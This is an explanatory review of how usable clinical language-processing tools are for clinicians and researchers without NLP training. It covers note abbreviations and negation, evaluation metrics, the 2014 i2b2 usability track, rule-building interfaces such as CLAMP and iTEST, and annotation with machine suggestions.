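# Usability of clinical language-processing tools for clinicians and researchers without NLP training

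## Clinical text, its users, and how tools are measured

Clinical natural language processing (clinical NLP) is software that finds or produces information in the free text that clinicians type or dictate into patient records, such as progress notes, letters, discharge summaries and reports. Hospitals and research groups use it to find patients for a study, fill a research database, search a long record before an appointment and, more recently, draft summaries. Most people who work with the output are clinicians or medical researchers. These domain experts know what the text means but have no training in NLP or in machine learning, which fits a model to examples instead of programming it rule by rule. In this field, a tool is usable if a domain expert can get it running, control what it does, and notice when it is wrong.

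### Why so much of the record is free text

An electronic health record holds structured data, such as diagnosis codes, laboratory values and vital signs, alongside unstructured text and images. A widely repeated estimate is that about 80% of the data is unstructured. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate in a review of 226 studies published between 2014 and March 2024.

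Clinicians still write free text because fixed fields record some information badly. In an example from *Multimodal data for predictive medicine* (2026), a field can hold a low blood pressure, but the judgement that septic shock is the likely cause needs a sentence. *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records* (2016) notes that clinicians also write text when no code fits the finding, or when looking for the code would take longer than typing.

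Better record systems have not ended the habit of writing free text. Golburean, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Physicians’ Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text*, observed and interviewed 14 physicians in a Norwegian surgical department that had moved to a system built for structured entry. The physicians entered more information in structured fields, partly because the system would not let them proceed otherwise. They still preferred to write free text where they could, and they distrusted the structured list of a patient's conditions because they knew how often colleagues left it unfilled. One remarked that a patient with many illnesses then "looks healthy on paper". In *Clinical evaluation of MiADE* (2026), a study of software that suggests structured diagnoses, over 85% of the clinicians surveyed rated structured recording as important or very important. Yet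 clinicians in the study often disregarded the problem lists as incomplete and relied on their notes, which kept the lists incomplete. A researcher who queries only the coded fields will therefore miss patients whose conditions are recorded only in the notes.

### What makes notes hard to process

Pathology and radiology reports tend to follow a standard form, but notes do not, and abbreviations are the most obvious obstacle. *No BLT* (2026), an article on acronyms in medical records, opens with a real progress note whose history begins "PAD, CKD, HTN, HLD, DM, CAD w/ prior CABG", which lists six diagnoses and a bypass operation. *Diagnosis decoded* (2025) found that 92.0% of diagnosis sections in German discharge summaries contained abbreviations, which made up 14.5% of all words in those sections. Many abbreviations have several meanings. "CA" can stand for carcinoma, coronary artery, cancer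 antigen or circa. *Evaluating the Impact on Clinical Task Efficiency* (Park, Watson and colleagues, 2022) points out that "CHD" means chronic heart disease in cardiology, congenital heart disease in pediatrics and congenital hip dislocation in orthopedics, so a lookup table cannot identify the right meaning without information about who wrote the note.

Spelling adds to the trouble. A search for the exact word "atrial" passes over "atriall", and one for "anticoagulant" passes over "anti-coagulant".

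Negation is harder because a note can contain the right terms but mean the opposite. "No TIA or CVA" contains two terms that a search for stroke should find (transient ischemic attack and cerebrovascular accident), but it means that the patient had neither. It can also be unclear which terms a negation covers. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (2026) gives the example "Diarrhea, nausea negative" from Japanese primary care, which could deny both symptoms or only nausea. Even human experts would struggle to agree on its meaning.

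Clinical notes also contain a lot of copied text. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analyzed 104 million notes from one US health system and counted a word as duplicated if it fell in a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Half of all words (50.1%) were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. They attribute the copying to the software rather than to careless authors, because it requires a new document for every visit and every author, and copying is the main way to keep old but relevant facts in view. For anyone mining the text, a mistake repeated in five later notes looks like a fact that was confirmed six times.

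In a study of one intensive care unit, *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) found that copied text made up 50% of the notes by resident physicians, templates 34%, and typing or dictation 16%. A single reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes with medication records, orders and test reports, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. Of these errors, 61% omitted something that had happened, such as an antibiotic order missing from the plan. Others contradicted the record, such as a note that listed quetiapine as on hold while the patient was still receiving it. Software that reads only the notes can extract "quetiapine on hold" accurately and still give the user false information.

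A note can also contradict itself. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) shows a note in which the patient denies diabetes but takes metformin, a diabetes drug, and has a long-term blood sugar value (HbA1c) of 7%. Of the five language models tested, all old by the time of publication, three classified the patient as diabetic and two did not. Before scoring the models, the researchers had to set two conventions for the answer key. They counted a condition as present where notes conflicted and as absent where no note mentioned it. The second convention is common and convenient, but they acknowledge that a doctor may simply not have asked about the condition.

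Ambient documentation software now drafts some of this text from recordings of visits. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found in a 2025 survey of US hospitals that 73% used such software.

### Who judges the output, and what they do

A reader needs to understand colonoscopy to decide whether a phrase in a colonoscopy report means that the doctor took tissue. Fitting a statistical model to such phrases requires different training, and few people have both. In *An Interactive Tool for Natural Language Processing on Clinical Text*, Trivedi, Hwa and colleagues (2017) designed their tool on the assumption that its users would know the documents but not machine learning.

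Developers cannot easily close the gap themselves. Restricted access to notes was the most frequently reported difficulty in the studies reviewed by Kayira and colleagues, and 71.2% of those studies built their systems on documents from a single institution. A tool from elsewhere was therefore developed on other institutions' abbreviations, and someone who knows the local ones has to judge how well it handles them. Domain experts also supplied much of the training material, since 80.1% of the studies trained their models on hand-labeled text. Language models have reduced the need for labels in training, but testing still requires a set of correct answers to score against.

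Domain experts do five tasks with these tools, and most of the examples can come from a study of biopsies during colonoscopy.

- Annotate: mark passages or documents with labels, to train a model, to test it or to fill a research database. A gastroenterologist reads 30 reports and labels each "biopsy" or "no biopsy". If a machine suggests the labels before she starts, that is pre-annotation.
- Search: find the passages that bear on a question. An emergency doctor types "stroke" before deciding on a clot-dissolving drug. Concept search looks for the medical idea in all its wordings and also returns "CVA"; ordinary word search does not.
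- Correct: change an output that is wrong. A text classifier, a model that assigns a document, section or sentence to a category, has put a report under "no biopsy", and the user switches it. When the system retrains on such corrections and shows the new results for another round of review, the cycle is interactive machine learning.
- Instruct: tell a language model in writing what to extract. The instructions, field definitions and examples together form the specification, which might include the line "count a biopsy only if it took place at this visit". The usual purpose is chart abstraction, or chart review: turning the notes of a record into defined fields of a table.
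- Check: compare an output with the record. The table has "biopsy: yes" for one patient, and the user clicks a source link, which opens the passage on which the entry rests.

### Counting a tool's errors

Nearly every evaluation uses the same three measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall (or sensitivity) is the share of true items that the tool flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

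precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 40 of 200 colonoscopy reports mention a biopsy. A tool flags 36 reports, and 30 of those do mention one. Precision is 30/36, or 0.83. Recall is 30/40, or 0.75. F1 is 0.79. The tool sorted 184 of the 200 reports correctly, so its accuracy is higher, at 92%, but a tool that flagged nothing would still reach 80%.

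The tool makes 16 errors in the example. Six are reports it flagged wrongly, and a user who reads all 36 flagged reports will come across them. The other ten are reports it should have flagged but did not. Nothing on the screen points to these omissions, which are among the 164 unflagged reports, and a user who opened unflagged reports at random would find one omission in about every 16. Users can therefore estimate precision during ordinary work, but estimating recall requires someone to read reports the tool left out.

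Text generated by a language model raises the same difficulty. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), a study of generated discharge instructions, distinguishes omissions, which leave out information needed for safe care, from hallucinations, which add clinical information with no basis in the reference text. Unlike an omission, a hallucination is visible in the text, but readers may still overlook it, as they may any other visible error. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, rewrite psychiatric notes for patients. The model changed "No suicidality" to a statement that the patient expressed no suicidal thoughts, which reads well but loses the psychiatrist's assessment of intentions and behavior.

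All these scores depend on a reference standard, the set of answers that people have decided to count as correct. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the expected agreement, so 1 is full agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two reviewers who screened titles and abstracts for Kayira and colleagues agreed on 96% of them, but their kappa was only 0.54 because more than 95% of the papers were excluded, and two people who exclude most papers will often agree by chance.

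Routine hospital data are an even weaker reference standard. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (2026) reports that a manual review of radiation oncology data found about 7.5% of the routine reference values to be wrong. A tool that gives the correct value in these cases is marked wrong, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between two tools' scores.

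### Measuring the user's side

Usability studies also collect data about the person using the tool. In think-aloud testing, participants say what they are thinking while they work, and the researcher records their speech and screen. This shows where people get stuck and what they believe the software is doing, but most studies have only a handful of participants, so the method is a poor way to estimate how common the problems are.

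The Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire NASA researchers developed in the 1980s, measures workload. After a task, the user rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, the user also compares the six in pairs to weight them. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* (2026) describes the weighted version as falling out of favor because it takes time, and uses the plain average instead. Ratings of 70, 10, 60, 40, 65 and 55 give a raw score of 50, and higher scores mean a heavier workload.

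The System Usability Scale (SUS) asks for agreement with ten statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements praise the system and even-numbered ones criticize it, so the scoring reverses the even ones:

odd items: points = answer − 1

even items: points = 5 − answer

SUS score = sum of the ten items' points × 2.5

Each item yields 0 to 4 points, and the total, which is not a percentage, runs from 0 to 100. Trivedi and colleagues published the full answer counts from the five people who tried their colonoscopy tool, so readers can follow the calculation. The counts below run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

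| Item, in short | Answers (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would use it often | 0, 1, 0, 3, 1 | 14 |
| 2. Needlessly complex | 0, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 13 |
| 3. Easy to use | 0, 0, 0, 5, 0 | 15 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 1, 2, 0, 2, 0 | 12 |
| 5. Functions well integrated | 0, 1, 0, 4, 0 | 13 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 17 |
| 7. Most people would learn it fast | 0, 0, 1, 3, 1 | 15 |
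| 8. Cumbersome | 1, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 16 |
| 9. Felt confident | 0, 0, 1, 3, 1 | 15 |
| 10. Much to learn first | 0, 3, 0, 2, 0 | 11 |

On item 4, an even-numbered item, one person answered 1, for 4 points; two answered 2, for 3 points each; and two answered 4, for 1 point each, making 12 points in total. The ten items add up to 141 points across the five people, so the mean score is 141 × 2.5 / 5 = 70.5.

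The customary benchmark is a mean of 68 with a standard deviation of 12.5. Hyzy, Bond and colleagues (2022) set out to test these figures for health apps in *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps*. The colonoscopy tool scored slightly above the benchmark mean. With five participants, though, changing one answer by one step shifts the mean by half a point, so five less favourable steps would have lowered the tool's score to 68.

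None of these questionnaires measures automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), participants missed more prescribing errors when a warning system failed to raise an alert than when they had no warning system.

A tool can thus do well on one of three measures (whether users like it, whether it makes them faster and whether they catch its errors) and poorly on the others. Park and colleagues measured user opinion and speed for a concept search. Of the users surveyed, 93% agreed that it would make clinical work more efficient than word search. The tasks took 17.9 minutes with concept search and 17.0 with word search, a difference that was not statistically significant, but answers were more accurate with concept search (88.1% against 83.7%). To measure whether users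 catch a tool's errors, an experimenter has to know where the output is wrong before the test starts, and then count how many of those errors users correct.

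## Installing a tool and understanding its output

A domain expert can notice a tool's errors only if they can run the tool and understand its output. In the i2b2 challenges, research teams test clinical NLP software on shared sets of patient notes. In 2014 the organizers added a track on how hard it was to run such software and understand its output. *Ease of adoption of clinical natural language processing software* (Zheng, Vydiswaran et al., 2015) describes the track and its results.

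### The 2014 i2b2 usability track

Eight teams submitted software, and five systems reached testing. MedEx and MedXN extract medications, MIST removes details that identify the patient, CliNER finds clinical terms of specified types, and BioMEDICUS is a general package for analyzing clinical text.

Twelve volunteers followed a script in which they had to learn a system's purpose from its website, process a few sample documents with it, and interpret the result. Four were experts with computer science degrees. They also installed every system on a clean Linux machine and had 48 hours for the whole job. The other eight, the "end users", were master's students in health informatics at the University of Michigan, six of whom had clinical degrees (two physicians, two nurses and two pharmacists).

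Two of the researchers tried installing the tools beforehand and found some far too difficult for an average user, so the end users, who were students, received copies that were already installed and working, along with written help with Linux. The students had also used command lines in programming courses, and many were heading for careers in hospital IT. A practicing clinician who had to download and install the tools would probably have done worse.

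For most steps, the evaluators chose a rating of 2 (effortless or nearly so), 1 (somewhat easy, with challenges), 0 (somewhat difficult) or −1 (extremely difficult, or the evaluator gave up). The table shows the mean ratings for using each system and for interpreting its output.

| System | Interface | Installation (min) | Use: experts | Use: end users | Output: experts | Output: end users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
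| BioMEDICUS | command line | 112 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| CliNER | command line | 58.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| MedEx | command line | 2 | 1.00 | −0.38 | 1.25 | −0.63 |
| MedXN | graphical | 6 | 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| MIST | graphical | 12.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| Average | | 38.2 | 0.60 | −0.35 | 0.45 | −0.53 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that end users generally found the systems "extremely difficult", which is a little strong for averages that fall between "somewhat" and "extremely" difficult. But the averages hide the fact that in more than half of the attempts, the user found the output nearly impossible to interpret or gave up on it. Eight people rated five systems, and their 40 ratings had a mean of −0.53, so the ratings added up to −21. Since −1, the score for these outcomes, was the lowest available, at least 21 of the ratings must have been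 −1.

A graphical interface did not guarantee a good rating. MIST had one, and its website explained its purpose best, but end users rated it no easier to use than BioMEDICUS. Across the systems, experts' and end users' ratings correlated strongly for ease of use but not for interpreting output. Experts rated MedEx highest of the five for interpreting output, while end users gave it −0.63. Five systems and twelve people are too few to rank the tools, and Zheng and colleagues warn against doing so, partly because the tools serve different purposes.

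### What went wrong

Most installation problems came from prerequisites, the other programs a system needs to run. BioMEDICUS needed seven. Some project websites listed only the names of the prerequisites, without links or guidance on which version to choose. Two of the four experts never got BioMEDICUS to work, and one never got CliNER to work.

The end users' problems started with the command line. One manual included the instruction Run "[UIMA_HOME]/bin/annotationViewer.sh", and several users typed the whole line, not realizing that "Run" was not part of the command or that the bracketed words stood for a folder on their own machine. Some systems printed nothing when a command worked, so users had to check the output folder for a new file. "I almost never knew if I was doing the right thing," one evaluator wrote. Several systems delivered their results in XML, a format of nested tags meant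 for other programs to read.

The evaluators' suggestions came down to five remedies:

- give more detailed instructions, written for the user's operating system
- show more useful feedback on the screen
- include screen walk-throughs, so that users know what to expect at each step
- keep jargon and acronyms out of material for end users
- package the prerequisites with the software.

By the time the results were published, BioMEDICUS already needed only three prerequisites, down from seven. But none of the five remedies addresses output format, which end users rated lowest.

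### Why unreadable output is a safety problem

Suppose a researcher runs a medication extractor on a discharge letter and finds no anticoagulant in the result. The patient may not be taking one, or the program may have missed it or stopped before reaching the medication list. A researcher who cannot tell these cases apart may wrongly record that the patient was not taking an anticoagulant.

Wrong entries are also harder to catch. If a file lists "warfarin" with two character positions, the user has to go back to the note and count characters to find out that the sentence said "not on warfarin". Zheng and colleagues did not plant errors in the output, so their study cannot show how many mistakes users would have missed.

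A more readable format is not hard to produce. *medspacyV* (Velamala, Sagheb Hossein Pour and colleagues, 2025) describes a desktop program that writes one table row for each term it finds. The row contains the matched words, the full sentence, the section of the note, and true-or-false columns for negation, uncertainty and family history. A separate window highlights the terms in the note itself. A clinician can read a row without training and see at once if the negation column is wrong, but the table has no rows for terms the program missed.

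### Replacing code with a graphical interface

Clinical NLP software usually works as a pipeline. One component splits the note into sentences, another splits sentences into words, and later ones recognize section headings, find medical terms, decide whether the writer negated them, and match them to codes. Connecting these components used to take programming. *CLAMP*, a toolkit by Soysal, Wang and colleagues (2017), lets the user drag the components into a window in the right order and click on each to change its settings. The user can also label notes in the same program and train a new term finder on them.

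Soysal and colleagues timed themselves building two pipelines with CLAMP. One, which sorted patients into current, past and non-smokers, took about four hours to build and reached accuracies of 0.89 to 0.95. The other, for laboratory tests, took about 12 hours, including eight for annotation. Its F1 was 0.98 for test names, 0.85 for their values and 0.81 for linking the two. These times are for the toolkit's developers, who left formal usability testing to future work and conceded that some tasks are too complex for a graphical interface. Users must also make decisions that require some knowledge of NLP, such as which features of the text the statistical model should use.

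In *Development and validation of natural language processing pipelines*, Poploski, Wang and colleagues (2026) used CLAMP to extract information from reports of knee ligament reconstructions. A physical therapist working on a PhD annotated all 437 reports, and the pipeline extracted the most important items, such as the side of surgery and the type of graft, with F1 scores between 0.87 and 1. The team cut its list of items from 104 to 38, partly because many were too rare to learn from. It also dropped CLAMP's automatic matching to standard medical codes, which produced about three wrong or unwanted labels for every correct one. The work took more than CLAMP's drag-and-drop interface: the team also used SAS, PostgreSQL and R, and included people from computing and biomedical informatics. Poploski and colleagues still describe CLAMP as a tool for non-experts, but one with "a learning curve".

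Other developers tried to make their tools easier to learn. *BENTO* (Jin, Li and Yu, 2020) puts the pipeline on a web page as a flowchart, which spares the user a complicated installation, but the paper reports no test with users. In *Clinical Annotation Research Kit (CLARK)* (Pfaff, Crosskey and colleagues, 2020), a clinician defines clues and the software trains a classifier on them. Users must write the clues as regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text. One published example, `(denies|no).{0,35}pelvic pain`, finds "denies" or "no" followed within 35 characters by "pelvic pain". It correctly matches "denies any pelvic pain", but it also matches "no fever but severe pelvic pain", which means the opposite. CLARK averages its clues over all of a patient's notes, so one false match may do little harm, but a beginner could easily write such a pattern without seeing the problem.

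Pfaff and colleagues trained clinician-researchers to write simple expressions, though they had not done a formal usability study. *Cohort profile* (2021), which describes a tuberculosis database built with a similar rule tool, reports that writing rules typically takes two people, a clinician who knows the subject and an "interpreter" who knows the notation. In medspacyV, users edit the rules for medical terms in an Excel sheet, which is easier to use. However, its pilot user was a senior statistical programmer, and Velamala and colleagues do not claim that the program is free of difficulties.

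### Building rules from blocks

*An Intelligent Trial Eligibility Screening Tool Using Natural Language Processing* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes iTEST, which checks whether a patient meets the criteria for a clinical trial. iTEST replaces the notation with blocks that snap together. It uses Blockly, Google's system for building programs from such blocks, which is common in programming lessons and prevents invalid combinations. One block might hold a laboratory condition such as "Platelets <100,000", and another a medical concept to look for in certain types of document. Other blocks add a time limit or join two conditions with AND.

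The software turns the blocks into rules and applies them to the patient's laboratory values and to the concepts found in the notes by MetaMap Lite, a term finder from the US National Library of Medicine. The clinician sees a checklist with a yes or no for each criterion. Red dots mark the documents with relevant information, and opening a document shows its key terms highlighted.

Hu and colleagues tested the checklist with six physicians and six nurse practitioners at a hospital in Taiwan. After ten minutes of training, each assessed four real stroke patients, two with iTEST and two with the ordinary record system. Half started with iTEST and half with the ordinary system. For each patient, they completed two checklists, a familiar one for clot-dissolving treatment and an unfamiliar one for a trial of the drug milvexian. Accuracy was the share of criteria answered correctly.

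| Median result | Ordinary record | iTEST | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 1.00 | <.001 |
| Minutes per checklist | 3.18 | 2.44 | .004 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 62.8 | 39.7 | .02 |
| Usability (SUS) | 46.3 | 71.3 | .01 |

For the familiar checklist, accuracy improved but time and workload did not change significantly. The researchers had also picked patients with long, complicated histories, some with contraindications that were hard to find in outpatient notes. Highlighting helps most in such cases. Although the median accuracy was 1.00, accuracy on the criterion "diabetes with prior stroke" rose from 0.54 to 0.75, so a quarter of those answers were still wrong with iTEST.

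The researchers configured all the rules in advance, and no participant wrote or changed one, so the experiment did not test the blocks. The main reason for using blocks is to let clinicians write their own rules. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, it is still unknown whether clinicians can do this.

Hu and colleagues' own checks suggest that writing a valid rule is only part of the job. Before the experiment, they compared MetaMap Lite's output with 61 documents that two clinicians had annotated. For "anticoagulant", F1 was 0.33. The software misread unusual negations and failed to recognize specific drugs as anticoagulants. The team repaired the rule by adding five drug names, including warfarin and apixaban. A clinician who had built the original rule would have seen a sensible block labeled "anticoagulant" and no sign that it missed patients on apixaban. If such a patient is then given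 a clot-dissolving drug, the mistake can contribute to a fatal bleed. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing every new criterion on a small set of annotated records before using it. This is sound advice, but clinicians who can assemble the blocks also need annotated records and must know how to measure errors.

### What still takes technical help in 2026

Language models require much less notation because users can describe what to extract in ordinary language. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025) presents a tool meant for clinicians who don't know programming or prompting. Someone still has to obtain the notes, choose the right ones and run the model on a system that can legally be used for patient data.

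Privacy law is only one obstacle to getting the notes. Kayira and colleagues also point to hospitals' own rules, which often go beyond the law to limit liability, and to record systems that do not exchange data well. Poploski and colleagues got their reports from a university data service that first removed identifying details, and they kept the reports on an approved server. A tool that works inside the live record faces tighter limits. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* (2026) describes hospital systems that share data only through limited, sometimes fragile interfaces, restrict access by user role, and log it for audit.

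Choosing notes requires knowledge of the database as well as of medicine. Poploski and colleagues selected patients by a procedure code and then had to exclude 303 cases because the report was missing or the procedure, such as a shoulder operation, had been miscoded. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with seven cancer research teams in which clinicians needed hours of discussion with data scientists to get the right notes.

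Clinical language tools have most recently come to depend on local hosting, because many hospitals cannot send notes to an outside company's model and must run one on their own servers. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026) lists what this requires, including specialized processors, secure storage, security monitoring, version control and engineers, and warns that smaller hospitals may not be able to afford it. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (2026) describes a German university hospital that hosted a model for 322 users. Of 91 survey respondents, 64 rated the system's reliability and speed as moderately or extremely high, but the hospital found the work expensive and technically demanding, and concluded that it could not match the infrastructure of a company like OpenAI.

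Hardware is becoming less of a problem. *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* (2026) notes that capable models with downloadable weights now run on fairly modest machines. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) is a tutorial to help clinicians and researchers use such models on mental health notes.

Downloading a model does not provide everything needed to use it. A Japanese university hospital has published the code of its language-model platform, but according to *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the code is for reading only. It does not run without the hospital's internal services and documents, which other hospitals cannot download.

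## Marking up text by hand and with machine suggestions

Domain experts usually use an annotation program to label notes for training and testing language-processing tools. The program displays the text and records what they mark. A labeling mistake has wider effects than an ordinary mistake in a chart, because the finished labels become the reference standard for every tool tested on those notes.

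*Evaluating the Effects of Noninteractive and Machine-Assisted Interactive Manual Clinical Text Annotation* (South, 2014) documents one annotation project from start to finish. For a 2010 i2b2 challenge, 12 part-time annotators spent six months marking up 826 hospital notes. Most had clinical training, for example as nurses, and the organizers did not assume they had used annotation software before.

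### From guideline to exported file

The annotators worked in Knowtator, a plug-in for a knowledge-modeling program. Users follow much the same steps in later tools, such as eHOST, which South helped to build, and the browser-based brat and INCEpTION. An annotator might mark up a sentence like this invented one: "Chest X-ray shows possible left lower lobe pneumonia, started ceftriaxone."

1. Read the guideline, which defines what to mark and how many of the surrounding words to include. In 2010, each annotator had one to two and a half hours of individual training on the guideline and the software.
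2. Select a span, usually by dragging the mouse across the words. The annotator has to decide whether the problem is "pneumonia", "left lower lobe pneumonia" or the whole phrase from "possible" onwards.
3. Choose a label. The 2010 project had three: problem, test and treatment.
4. Set the attributes. Each problem needed one of six values: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, or belonging to someone other than the patient. Here the right value is "possible".
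5. Link related spans, for example to record that the doctor gave ceftriaxone for the pneumonia.
6. Compare and adjudicate. A second annotator labels the same note independently, and a third person settles the differences. eHOST shows the two versions side by side, with a wavy red line under each discrepancy.
7. Export the labels. Knowtator and eHOST write them to a separate XML file and leave the note itself unchanged.

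Annotators usually measure their agreement with F1 instead of kappa. According to the manual for GATE, a text-analysis toolkit, kappa suits tasks in which everyone labels the same fixed list of items. Annotators who choose their own spans have no such list. F1 avoids this problem by treating one person's labels as correct and scoring the other's against them.

In the 2010 project, Knowtator logged 593 hours of marking, but the organizers paid for 1,378 hours including reviews, or about 1.7 hours per note.

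### Where the design of the task causes errors

Many disagreements between annotators are about where a span starts and ends. In 2010, agreement on medical terms was 0.85 when both annotators had to select exactly the same characters and 0.91 when overlapping selections counted as a match. *Is Boundary Annotation Necessary?* (Andrade, Yada and Aramaki, 2024) tested whether annotators need to mark exact boundaries. Four people with medical backgrounds marked diseases and symptoms in 100 Japanese case reports by selecting exact spans, by dragging roughly across the term, or by clicking once anywhere in it. The looser methods cut annotation time by up to 25% and improved agreement by up to 10%, but models trained on the resulting labels performed somewhat worse. Whether a span includes "left lower lobe" rarely matters to a clinician who only wants to know which patients had pneumonia.

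Attributes matter much more, and people often get them wrong. Annotators had first marked as present 38% of the problems that the final 2010 reference standard lists as hypothetical, 37% of the conditional ones and 31% of the possible ones. Because of this kind of error, a note that says "Return if chest pain develops" can put a patient in a database as having chest pain. The organizers modified Knowtator so that annotators could not leave the attribute field blank, which prevents missing values but not wrong ones.

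Annotators must make finer distinctions when they have more labels to choose from. South later ran a project on de-identification, the removal of details that identify the patient, with 20 labels, compared with eight in an earlier i2b2 challenge. Without machine help, annotators' exact agreement was 0.84 for dates but only 0.61 for "other organization names" and 0.50 for "health care unit names". A clinic's name could easily fit either of the last two labels.

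Annotators most easily miss the steps that nothing on the screen prompts. In the 2010 project, agreement on links between terms was 0.59. When both annotators had marked a link, they agreed on its type almost every time (0.94), so most of the disagreement came from links that only one of them had marked.

Changing the rules partway through also confuses annotators. Annotators told South that they struggled to keep track of revisions, and one had largely stopped consulting the guideline because so much of it was out of date. They also asked each other for help on a discussion board. The board kept them motivated, but South warns that a confident colleague can lead a group towards the same wrong answer. An adjudicator who reviews only disagreements will miss these shared mistakes.

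For this reason, the 2010 adjudicators could also add and correct labels, and further rounds of review followed. F1 for links rose from 0.68 to 0.82 after adjudication and to 0.98 after the next review. Some of this rise comes from the scoring method, because South scored the labels against the final version and each round brought them closer to it.

Annotators also make errors when they cannot see the surrounding text. South assigned annotators full notes or single sentences, with or without machine suggestions for the medical terms.

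| What annotators saw | F1, terms | F1, attributes | F1, links | Seconds per annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 0.905 | 0.864 | 0.673 | 9.7 |
| Full note, suggestions | 0.886 | 0.845 | 0.625 | 10.0 |
| Single sentences | 0.887 | 0.835 | 0.660 | 13.2 |
| Single sentences, suggestions | 0.887 | 0.849 | 0.621 | 12.5 |

Without machine suggestions, annotators who saw only single sentences took over a third longer per annotation than those who saw the full note, and made more mistakes with attributes. A sentence such as "No longer an issue" means little without the one before it. The 12 annotators were spread over four conditions, so some of the differences may reflect the annotators rather than the display.

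### Machine suggestions and speed

With pre-annotation, the annotator confirms, edits or deletes the software's suggestions and adds any missing terms. MedCATtrainer, another tool that clinicians have used, works largely this way, with the user confirming or rejecting medical concepts that the software has found.

The suggestions in the 2010 experiment came from looking up phrases in medical vocabularies. They saved no time on full notes, and annotators disagreed about whether they helped. One said they "made me second guess myself", while another said having them was like being given a dot-to-dot drawing instead of a blank sheet of paper.

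Poor suggestions did not speed up annotation or improve its quality in South's de-identification experiment. Seven annotators each labeled 525 sample medical documents, about half of them with suggestions from BoB, a program trained on records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Without adaptation to the new documents, BoB had a recall of 0.20 and a precision of 0.42. Annotators could also use an eHOST function that finds every repeat of a phrase they have just marked, but they used it for fewer than 4% of their annotations. Each annotation took 13.6 seconds with help and 13.7 without, because annotators spent the time saved by correct suggestions on deleting wrong ones. Overall F1 against the reference standard was 0.86 without help and 0.81 with it.

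Software can improve its suggestions by learning from corrections. Gobbel, Garvin and colleagues (2014), in *Assisted annotation of medical free text using RapTAT*, tested a tool that does this. RapTAT marks likely phrases in a batch of about 20 notes, a reviewer corrects them, and the software retrains on the corrected notes before marking the next batch. *Assisted annotation of biomedical text using rapTAT, an online learning-based tool* describes the annotator's job as shifting from finding and labeling phrases to "review and correction".

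Reviewers labeled 404 notes for concepts related to the quality of heart failure care, either by hand or with suggestions from RapTAT. The F1 of the suggestions started between 0.5 and 0.6 and passed 0.80 within three batches, or about 60 notes. By the end, reviewers using RapTAT took about half as long per batch as they had at the start. Reviewers who worked by hand did not speed up, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

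With practice, South's annotators went from 25 seconds per annotation in their first batch to 12 in their tenth, a larger gain than most tools offer. Comparing unassisted work in the first week with assisted work in the second will therefore make the software look more helpful than it is. *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling* (2016) describes a design that guards against this. Participants labeled drug information without help, then with two levels of suggestions, and finally without help again.

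Other trials from this period found smaller time savings than RapTAT's. *Pre-annotating Clinical Notes and Clinical Trial Announcements for Gold Standard Corpus Development* (Lingren, Deleger and colleagues, 2012) reported savings of 2.89% to 29.1% per entity in experiments that included 1,655 clinical notes. According to South's summary, the group's later full study found a significant saving with no effect on agreement or accuracy. *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction* (2018) compared CLEAN, a tool with built-in suggestions, with brat. Annotators took 7.3 minutes per note with CLEAN and 8.3 with brat, but the difference was not statistically significant. Note length clearly affected annotation time.

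Timings like these leave out the work of preparing the software. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (2021) found that machine suggestions sped up the labeling of pathology reports without much change in quality, but a de-identification program first had to be adapted to Australian names and addresses.

### Letting the model choose what to label

RapTAT changes what annotators see in a note but not which notes they label. In active learning, the model also chooses the next item, typically the one whose label it is least certain about. For example, a model that already recognizes "pneumonia" learns more from "cannot exclude early consolidation" than from another plain example, which adds little. *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition* (Chen, Lask and colleagues, 2017) describes a program for labeling clinical terms that uses this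 method.

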